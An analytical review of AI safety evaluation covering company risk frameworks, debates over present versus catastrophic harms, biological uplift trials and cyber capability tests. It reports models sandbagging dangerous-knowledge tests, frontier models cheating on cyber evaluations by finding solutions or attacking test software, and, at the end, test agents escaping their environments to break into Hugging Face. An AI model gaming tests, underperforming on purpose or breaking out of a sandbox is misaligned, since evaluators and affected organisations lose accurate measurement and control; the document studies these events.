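The lack of a threshold is also a weak explanation for the omission. Karnofsky deliberately left out harms that build up through many small incidents. Unreliability is the easiest harm to give a threshold once someone specifies the use, as the shut-off valve shows. The code also doesn't require capability levels in every case. A company must define measurable levels for the four specified risks, including at least one that its model has not reached, but it may use different criteria for any other risk if levels are unsuitable. The company frameworks omit these harms because companies wrote them to prevent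 other harms.

### Who gets to define safety

Companies choose their own thresholds, which is the arrangement Starr warned against. Critics of benchmarks think even choosing what to measure is a political decision. Eriksson and colleagues found wide agreement among the researchers they reviewed that benchmarks reflect the values and commercial interests of the people who make them. A handful of elite institutions introduced the dominant datasets, and safety tests deal almost entirely with English. Companies also use good scores to attract customers and investors. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021.

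One study in the review found that scores on many popular safety benchmarks closely track a model's general ability. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as an improvement in safety. The study's term for this is "safetywashing". On dangerous-capability tests, developers are instead tempted to aim for low scores, because a high score brings extra obligations. In another study, researchers showed that this was possible by training models to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while maintaining their performance on harmless ones.

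Eriksson and colleagues found the studies for their review by starting from a well-known critique and following citations, and they included only work that was mainly about the failings of benchmarks. This is a good way to collect objections, but it can't show how common the problems are. The review also concentrated on automated tests, so its conclusions may not apply to red-teaming or laboratory trials.

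Still, the claim is well supported for company frameworks, since the companies wrote the rules, ran most of the tests and judged the results. Government testers weaken the claim somewhat. The UK institute writes its own tests, although it has no say over releases. Under the EU code, companies still set their own levels of acceptable risk, but they must justify them and show the full document to the EU's AI Office. In a *Nature* op-ed in September 2026, summarized by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf went further and called for independent oversight and meaningful penalties like those in aviation and banking.

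Khlaaf and Myers West want legislatures, courts and civil society to agree on how much risk from AI is tolerable, and they accept that this could take years or decades. Someone has to make decisions about new models in the meantime, so Karnofsky's argument for rough company frameworks, that the realistic alternative was nothing, has some force. But it supports letting companies set thresholds only until a public body is able to do so.

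### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harm

In 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes and disputes. Britain's House of Lords later warned that exaggerated fears for humanity's survival must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* questions each step of the causal claim that one concern distracts from another. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which draw attention away from present harms. But ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which may then have led more people to worry about extinction. Even if the talk did increase investment, people would not necessarily care less about present harms.

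The best direct evidence is about the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments run with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed only in subject matter. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms and, in the later studies, how likely the harms were and how much they would matter.

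The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though they should have fallen if worry were a fixed quantity. The 0.12 increase was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and also more likely to cause immediate harms.

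In the second study, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment (P = 0.051). The larger third study did not reproduce the drop. It found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Together, the experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make people care much less about bias or misinformation.

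The experiments are much weaker evidence about governments. A survey participant can give two harms high ratings without choosing between them, whereas an official with 20 staff has to decide what each of them works on. Years of coverage could also have effects that five headlines don't. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

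The UK institute is a useful case because its official remit changed. When the government launched it in 2023, it promised in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the institute would work on all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to loss of control. The government's founding paper for the institute listed societal impacts as one of four early priorities for testing, including psychological effects, loss of privacy, biased outputs, systemic discrimination and damage to democracy.

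On February 14, 2025, the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, with a new team to study criminal misuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said the institute's work wouldn't change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. But in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, a spokesman for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, said the government had previously committed to tackling a range of harms that it now risked leaving unaddressed.

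This was a real narrowing, and bias was the clearest loss. But it is weak evidence for the crowding-out claim, because the new team was to work on fraud and on AI-made images of child sexual abuse, which are present harms. The institute also kept some of its work on society. Its research areas still include human influence and societal resilience, and in April 2026 it published a study of how to make chatbots flatter their users less. The government replaced a broad idea of safety with one built around security and crime, and fear of extinction is only one possible reason. *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* linked the change to another, the government's growing interest in using AI for defense.

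The dispute over the EU code is similarly ambiguous. The third draft gave rights less weight relative to weapons and loss of control, but Tech Policy Press blamed pressure from companies. CDT also pointed out that the 2025 International AI Safety Report, best known for its warnings about advanced AI, classed privacy as a systemic risk. The evidence so far goes against crowding out among the public but doesn't settle whether it happens in institutions. Answering that would take records of how budgets and staff time changed as governments began to worry about catastrophe.

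### Why treat catastrophe separately

The main defense of a narrow focus is that some harms are too severe to learn about by experiencing them, and Starr's own categories help to explain why. Take a country of 10 million people with a limit of one death a year per 10,000 people. Accidents that kill 1,000 people every year meet that limit exactly, and so does a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an event that kills everybody. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same in both cases, but only the accidents leave survivors who can investigate and improve the rules.

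Safety engineers deal with this by measuring both individual risk, which is one person's yearly chance of dying, and societal risk, which is the probability of a single event with many deaths. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, Starr thought that democracies use both measures and that autocracies and military organizations rely too heavily on societal risk. Khlaaf and Myers West criticize current US policy for moving in the autocratic direction. Their own framework therefore supports a separate threshold for catastrophe as long as there are also thresholds that protect individuals, but the company frameworks have only the catastrophe threshold.

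Supporters also say that the narrow focus made agreement possible. People with very different views can agree that a chatbot shouldn't help anyone make a biological weapon, while "fairness" has several competing definitions. Sixteen companies signed the Seoul pledges in 2024, and the fight over the EU code suggests that a wider list is harder to negotiate. But nobody knows whether those companies would have refused a broader pledge, because the Seoul text let them choose which severe risks to cover. The EU code did end up with a longer list, but only by adding a condition that lets companies set much of it aside.

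The last reply is that other laws deal with other harms. This is a fairly good answer in the European Union, where the AI Act has separate requirements for high-risk uses, including standards of accuracy, and the Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms carry out regular audits. The answer is weaker in Britain. Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the technology department was handling bias through its work on AI assurance and its Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of ways to reduce discrimination. Neither is the same as having government scientists test the most advanced models for bias, which the institute had originally planned to do. For military AI, Khlaaf and Myers West agree that suitable standards already exist, but they object that defense departments did not apply them when trying out the new models.

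## Biological weapons: what tests and trials have shown

Much of the dispute over dangerous-capability evaluations in biology is about whether a model that answers virology questions better than virologists do would also help a beginner with the physical work of growing a virus. Researchers have tried to find out by giving people access to models and observing what those people can do.

### Two small effects in early 2024

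*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise run for the RAND Corporation, a US research organization. Fifteen small teams planned a biological attack, and all of them could use the internet. In each of four scenarios, two teams also had a chatbot, a different one for each team, both dating from around the summer of 2023. Evaluators scored the plans and thought none was likely to succeed. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference to the scores (P = 0.64).

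Some teams struggled to get past the chatbots' refusals, so the researchers added a team with long experience with language models. It scored almost twice as high as the corresponding teams. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team probably mattered more than whether it had a chatbot. Because of the refusals, though, the exercise provides little evidence about how useful the same chatbots would have been without safeguards.

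OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published the same month, describes a study of 100 people. Half were biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and the others were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. Participants answered questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, typically in about three hours, and graders scored the answers without knowing who had used the model. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The larger difference among the experts is hard to interpret because only the experts were given a version of GPT-4 that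 didn't refuse dangerous questions.

OpenAI described the effect as mild at most and too small to be conclusive. Critics objected to its statistics. OpenAI had required stronger evidence for each comparison, as researchers often do when they make many, because some will look significant by chance. Walsh (2024) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the result would have been significant without this correction. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* argues that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, and recommends that safety researchers publish both the corrected and uncorrected figures.

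Walsh thought that RAND and OpenAI had both overstated their conclusions, since their participants had written plans and answers but hadn't made anything. Skeptics could cite the lack of a statistically significant effect in either study, while worried readers could note that OpenAI's participants did slightly better with the model on almost every task, and that the models would improve.

### Models overtake the experts on paper

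Quick tests soon stopped offering much reassurance. LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, came out in July 2024. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reports that by September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75 percent on the LAB-Bench questions about fixing faulty laboratory instructions, while human experts with internet access scored about 79 percent. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher quoted in the article, predicted that companies would not be able to keep arguing for another year that their models were too weak to be dangerous.

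In 2025, Götting and colleagues released the Virology Capabilities Test, a much harder set of questions. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover practical laboratory problems but leave out explicitly hazardous material. OpenAI's o3 beat 94 percent of expert virologists on questions from their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both applied stronger biological safeguards to new models in 2025.

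The experts averaged only 21.1 percent on the questions without images, a figure that Reflection used as its human baseline in November 2026. Professional virologists can evidently do their jobs despite getting about four in five of these questions wrong. The questions may be unusually obscure, or experts may solve such problems at work by experimenting and asking colleagues. Either way, a high score isn't necessary for laboratory success, and nobody had shown that it was sufficient.

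Models can pass this knowledge on to novices, at least for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet. Overall accuracy was about 5 percent with only the internet and more than 17 percent with models. The paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and the percentage of correct answers was a little over three times as high. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 percent without a model and 27.7 percent with one. Experts scored 21.1 percent, although they may not have answered the same questions as the novices.

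### Beginners in a laboratory

The 153-person trial was the largest test of whether this help carries over to physical work. It took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited people with at most two weeks' experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. Earlier public trials in real laboratories had involved ten people or fewer, or had been brief.

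The organizers gave all participants four hours of training in how to use AI models, then randomly assigned 77 to use such models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could choose among the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a goal for each task but no other instructions, so they had to choose their own methods and materials. They could try each task as often as they liked, and the scientists who checked the results didn't know which group had produced them.

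There were five tasks. Three of them formed the core of the process for building a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus that participants made was a harmless one that can't reproduce by itself. The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many people completed all three. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives these success rates for the individual tasks:

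| Task | AI models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Joining pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

The percentages in the last row represent four people with models and five without. If two more people with models had finished, the ratio between the groups' success rates would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with the models having cut the success rate by three-quarters or having more than doubled it.

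The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the internet group's actual rate, a trial of this size had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers therefore added an analysis, not planned in advance, that combined all five tasks. They estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 percent probability that models helped at all.

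Other measures also suggest that the models helped modestly. On 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, the completion rate was higher among people with models. The difference in success at growing cells narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session, where 80 percent of those with models succeeded and 63 percent of those without. People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. But when asked what had helped most, both groups named YouTube ahead of any AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models lost some faith in them, while people without them became more confident that models would have helped.

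### Reassured and worried readers

The result surprised many experts, and some lowered their estimates of the danger. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 forecasters with strong track records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict it (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median prediction was that 27 percent of people with models would complete the core tasks. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40 percent, and the forecasters were closest, with 16 percent.

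The same people estimated the chance that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Estimates also became noticeably more similar, but this may not be due entirely to the trial result, because the forecasters had also seen one another's answers.

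Less reassuringly, more than half of the beginners who had only the internet kept human cells alive through repeated rounds of growth. The researchers had expected this task to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge, which people usually learn by practice and find difficult to write down. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for the biosecurity organization SecureBio, argues that biosecurity professionals rely too much on this obstacle. According to the paper, diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years to learn, but a beginner can learn basic techniques in days or weeks, and the simplest ways to misuse biology need only those.

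The trial partly contradicts them, since about 94 percent of participants failed to complete the core tasks even though most of the tasks used standard techniques. Skills that are easy to learn one at a time may be hard to combine. But the trial's 39 four-hour sessions total 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work, and a determined attacker could spend much longer.

The most important challenge to the reassuring reading came in November 2026 from *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), for which researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. They looked at the DNA task, the only one on which the group with models did worse. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way to join them. These choices can be worked out on a computer, so an AI model should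 have been able to help.

In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials appeared to have chosen correctly, but only 12 completed the task. That made practical skill look like the main obstacle. But many people had requested both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones, according to their notebooks. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Of those 29, 12 (41 percent) succeeded, compared with 20 percent of all 60 who requested materials.

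The 41 percent is a best case, because people who chose correctly may have been more capable in general, and some of the others would have failed in the laboratory anyway. Still, the reanalysis attributes much of the failure to the models' advice, which developers are improving, rather than to the novices' laboratory skills. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. If so, the trial is weaker evidence about current models than it first seemed.

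### Why trials fall behind

Four new leading models came out during the trial, and the paper appeared in February 2026, almost six months after the last session. One organizer, writing for METR, reports that a team of four worked on the project for more than a year. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

The organizer found money less of an obstacle than recruiting people who could run such a trial. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap once the participants are there. The organizer proposes a separate program that would run a new trial about every six months. Companies would still use quick tests for each release, and the trials would show how far to trust those tests.

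Companies would therefore rely on evidence about older models for a few months at a time. That may be tolerable when a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, but not when it has published the weights, because nobody can take them back. The organizer also wants companies to build their safeguards before a trial shows that they need them.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests using past trials to estimate how changes in benchmark scores relate to changes in uplift, then predicting a new model's uplift from its scores. Researchers would run another trial if the predicted uplift passed a set limit. The idea is sensible, but it requires data from several trials, and the only large laboratory trial found a much weaker effect than experts had expected from the benchmark scores.

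### Evidence from newer models

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described a laboratory trial of more advanced models as future work, though Reflection had begun laboratory trials of its own more capable models. The other evidence from 2026 comes from planning exercises and tests of models on their own.

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, report a large study by Amazon covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some participants used a model to plan an attack from the start. Others planned with only a search engine, and some of them later used the model to improve their plans. The biology participants had taken at least one relevant college course but hadn't finished a degree in the subject. Experts graded all the plans without knowing which had involved the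 model. They sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as highly as an expert's, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons.

Models tested by themselves have made progress but are still unreliable. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents three tasks that combine biology with programming, including writing code for laboratory robots. Every agent tested beat the median human expert on all three. In laboratory checks, a robot following code from OpenAI's o4-mini-high assembled DNA. But *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) found that although models could do many of the separate steps in planning DNA work, they often failed to combine them into a complete plan that would succeed. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, produced an acceptable plan 27 percent of the time and failed all ten attempts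 at 14 of the 50 planning tasks. The models rarely lacked basic knowledge, but they left out checks that an experienced biologist routinely makes.

This is a particular problem for beginners, who can't tell a sound plan from one with a single fatal mistake. An expert could correct the mistake and use the rest of the plan. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, suggests that people with some university training may gain more from models than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. If that is right, researchers who run trials with novices are studying the wrong people. The organizer writing for METR wants researchers to start designing trials with experts, but expects these to be considerably more difficult. Experts are harder to recruit, and there is no standard way to measure success at new research.

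Automation could eventually make practical skill matter less. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built a laboratory in which AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the equipment. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) points out that people still built the laboratory, prepared the chemicals and dealt with some of the breakdowns. The demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, not living cells, and don't show that a novice could use such a laboratory for dangerous work.

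### What result would settle the question

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes uplift as a standard measure, defined as people's performance with a model divided by their performance without it. A value of 1 means the model gave no help. If nobody can do a task unaided but some people can do it with the model, the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. Researchers would also test the model alone to learn whether the people were adding anything. Testing it alone is simple for written questions but would require robots for laboratory work.

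By this measure, the models in the 2025 trial scored 0.79 on the core tasks, but that figure depends heavily on the results of one or two participants. The paper recommends making trials large enough to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold improvement. Given the internet group's success rate of 6.6 percent, a standard calculation puts the required size at about 60 people per group to detect a fivefold improvement and more than 500 per group to detect a doubling. Active Site's trial was large enough to detect a fivefold improvement but far too small to detect a doubling reliably.

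The paper also recommends that researchers stop treating "no significant difference" as a sign of safety. Instead, they should state in advance the largest effect they would consider acceptable, then show that the data rule out anything larger. The 2025 trial would have met a limit of a fivefold improvement but not a twofold one. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues call for combining uplift studies with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk, which shows that the choice of limit is still unsettled.

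A better trial would therefore supply much of the missing evidence, but both sides could still dismiss its results. If novices did badly, a worried expert could say they hadn't learned to use the models well; in the 2025 trial, 40 percent of those with models never uploaded a picture of their work. If novices did well, a skeptic could say that a harmless virus in a fully equipped laboratory is a poor substitute for a weapon. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends checking whether performance on one safe task predicts performance on similar ones, which would partly answer the skeptic's objection.

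It helps if people say beforehand how they would interpret each result. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25 percent of people with newer models completed the core tasks, compared with 5 percent of people without. Their median estimate of the probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. If half the people with models succeeded, it rose to 1.3 percent. These forecasters regard the trial as relevant evidence, but even a very strong result would leave most of them thinking an outbreak very unlikely in any one year. The increase could still justify expensive precautions. For an outbreak that did $1 trillion of damage, going from 0.3 to 0.7 percent would add $4 billion to the expected damage for that year.

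## Cyberattacks: what tests showed and what followed

Researchers can compare models' scores on cybersecurity tests with real attacks, whereas those who test for biological risk have no record of AI-assisted attacks to use. Criminals and governments attack computer systems every day, software makers publish records of the flaws they fix, and an AI agent needs no laboratory to attempt an attack. In the summer of 2026, some of the models under test also attacked real organizations, which gave researchers evidence that nobody had planned to collect.

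### Puzzles and practice networks

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, evaluators hide a "flag", a string of letters and numbers, in a small computer system, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Each puzzle tests one skill, such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a suite of 96 such tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest suit someone with technical training but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst, while the hardest usually require ten or more years' experience.

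A real attack involves dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from initial reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A second range, "Cooling Tower", imitates a network that includes industrial equipment.

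The ranges are easier to attack than real networks because the model starts with access, nobody is defending the network, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. Success on a range is therefore evidence only that a model can take over a small, poorly defended network once somebody has given it access.

### AISI's results

AISI has tracked models' cyber abilities since 2023. According to its April 2026 report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks, and no model completed an expert-level one before April 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had just announced, succeeded on expert-level tasks 73 percent of the time. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, which it did in three of ten attempts, and it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.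 The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

Within weeks these results were out of date. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished it in six of ten and Cooling Tower in three of ten. A company can evidently make a model substantially better at attacking networks without renaming it, so a rule that requires tests only when a new model comes out could miss the improvement.

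AISI also estimates how long each puzzle would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the figure was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, gives a revised estimate of 4.7 months. At that rate task length would grow nearly sixfold in a year, rather than almost threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above even the faster trend.

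Nobody could say how far above, because only six of the puzzles would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. It did so with each attempt limited to 2.5 million tokens, far fewer than the 100 million AISI allows on the ranges. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a figure. AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of the puzzles and relied on expert estimates for the rest. The direction of the trend is well established, since METR's separate tests of software work gave a similar doubling time of 4.2 months, but AISI's puzzles could no longer measure the best models properly.

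Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, has a harder test called FrontierCyber, which asks models to attack current software and devices with no deliberately planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, on 226 challenges.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
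| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the "hard" challenges than on the "easy" ones, so the labels may be a poor guide to what models find difficult. The overall increase, from 34 challenges to 86, is stronger evidence of improved capability. GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws, including one that let it run its own code on a widely used database system. This is close to direct evidence of a dangerous capability, because the targets were products that people use. But an attack on a common browser succeeded only because Irregular had turned off one of the browser's main protections. On a separate set of tasks about evading detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent and its predecessor 51. An attacker needs that skill against an alert defender, and AISI's ranges do not test it.

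A model can also get a flag without the skill that the puzzle is meant to measure, by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the software that runs the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes tried this, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8 percent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. When AISI asked the models afterward, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. AISI reads the records of its published tests by hand and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its scores. Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, however, significantly affected METR's evaluation of that model.

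### The dispute over Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave access only to selected partners. It said that AI models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic feared what attackers would do with such a model and wanted the makers of important software to use it first. Through this effort, called Project Glasswing, it offered partners up to $100 million worth of use. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic also published a 244-page account of the model, its first for a model it was not selling.

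Within days, Heidy Khlaaf criticized Anthropic for not comparing the model with existing automated security tools, in an *Observer* article excerpted by the AI Now Institute as *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*. She said Anthropic had also not published false-positive rates, which show how often a reported flaw is not real. A tool that reports 1,000 flaws mostly creates work if only ten are real. She added that withholding the model made it harder for outside experts to check Anthropic's claims while strengthening its image as the company that puts safety first. In June she called the announcement "a marketing post", according to the AI Now Institute.

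In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that the ability was not new. He pointed to research from 2024 in which GPT-4 exploited 87 percent of the known flaws it was given. Anthropic had already said that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown flaws. Newport considered Mythos Preview's score of 83.1 percent on a well-known benchmark, compared with 66.6 percent for Opus 4.6, solid but incremental progress. He suspected that the new model might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a few benchmarks.

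Newport also drew on security researchers' reactions collected by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticizing AI companies' claims. One researcher, Philo Groves, noted that the model's much-publicized attack on the Firefox browser worked only with certain security features off and built on flaws that Opus had found. Anthropic's own figures partly support this caution. Mythos Preview fully succeeded in 72 percent of its attempts on Firefox, but in only 4.4 percent once Anthropic removed two flaws that Firefox's developers had already fixed.

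Others reported that small, freely available models could find the same flaws as Mythos Preview, but the small models had an easier task. A start-up called AISLE had given them the faulty piece of code, often with a hint, while Mythos Preview had to search whole programs in which nearly everything was fine. As one of Newport's readers pointed out, AISLE's own report described its results as an upper limit on what the small models would manage in a fully autonomous search. AISLE argued in the same report that a well-designed system would narrow the search in much the same way, but it had not shown that its own system could.

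### What Epoch AI found

In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two abilities that an attacker needs and that much of the argument had treated as one. The first is finding a flaw, and the second is writing an exploit, a method of using the flaw to do something the software's owner doesn't want.

Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and fitted a trend to scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90 percent interval: three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five). The intervals overlap, and on some tests the two models looked equal. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports one set of results from AISI's expert-level puzzles in which GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent and Mythos Preview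 68.6, a difference within the margin of error. Epoch AI explains that some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview and others used benchmarks that were nearly saturated. The gap was clearest on newer and harder tests.

No benchmark that still had room for higher scores measured how well models find flaws in source code, so Epoch AI counted the serious flaws in real products recorded by 21 notable organizations. The count was 142 percent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. The rise began in the month Anthropic released the model to its partners.

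But the partners had also received a lot of free computing. If they spent 3.6 times as much on searching, and each dollar found as many flaws as it would have with an older model, the count would rise by the same factor even if the new model were no better. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to give the old and new models the same code and the same budget, and no such comparison was public. The number of reported flaws was also rising before Mythos. A penetration tester, writing in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?*, notes that 2025 had already set an annual record, although a gradual rise would not explain such a sudden jump.

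The best-known counterexample comes from curl, a code library that other programs use to transfer data. Its maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners on the code before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. The result does suggest that, but curl is also among the most heavily checked programs in the world and may have had few flaws left to find. The result is therefore a poor guide to how Mythos Preview would perform on software that nobody has scanned.

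Epoch AI concluded that the model was much better than earlier models at writing exploits, but that its advantage at finding flaws was unclear. That advantage might mainly be that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter, because a model that can write a working exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real. That alone could save human experts a lot of time.

Khlaaf's criticism of the missing figures has held up best. Cloudflare and even curl's maintainers said false alarms were fairly few, but users' remarks can't replace a measured rate, and four of the five reports to curl were wrong. She was only partly right about independent checks, because AISI had access to the model and published its results. However, AISI tested simulated attacks and did not examine the claim about thousands of flaws.

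Newport was right that earlier models could find and exploit flaws, and right to want outside confirmation. His guess that Mythos Preview was mainly tuned for benchmarks does not fit the model's results on AISI's ranges or on the newer tests that Epoch AI used, some of which appeared after he wrote. The charge of marketing is not much evidence for or against Anthropic's claims. The company had a commercial reason to make the model sound formidable, but the model was roughly as good at exploits as the company said.

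### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models try to exploit known flaws in real software. OpenAI loosened the safeguards that normally block hacking and launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly sealed in its own environment. Some of them broke into Hugging Face's systems.

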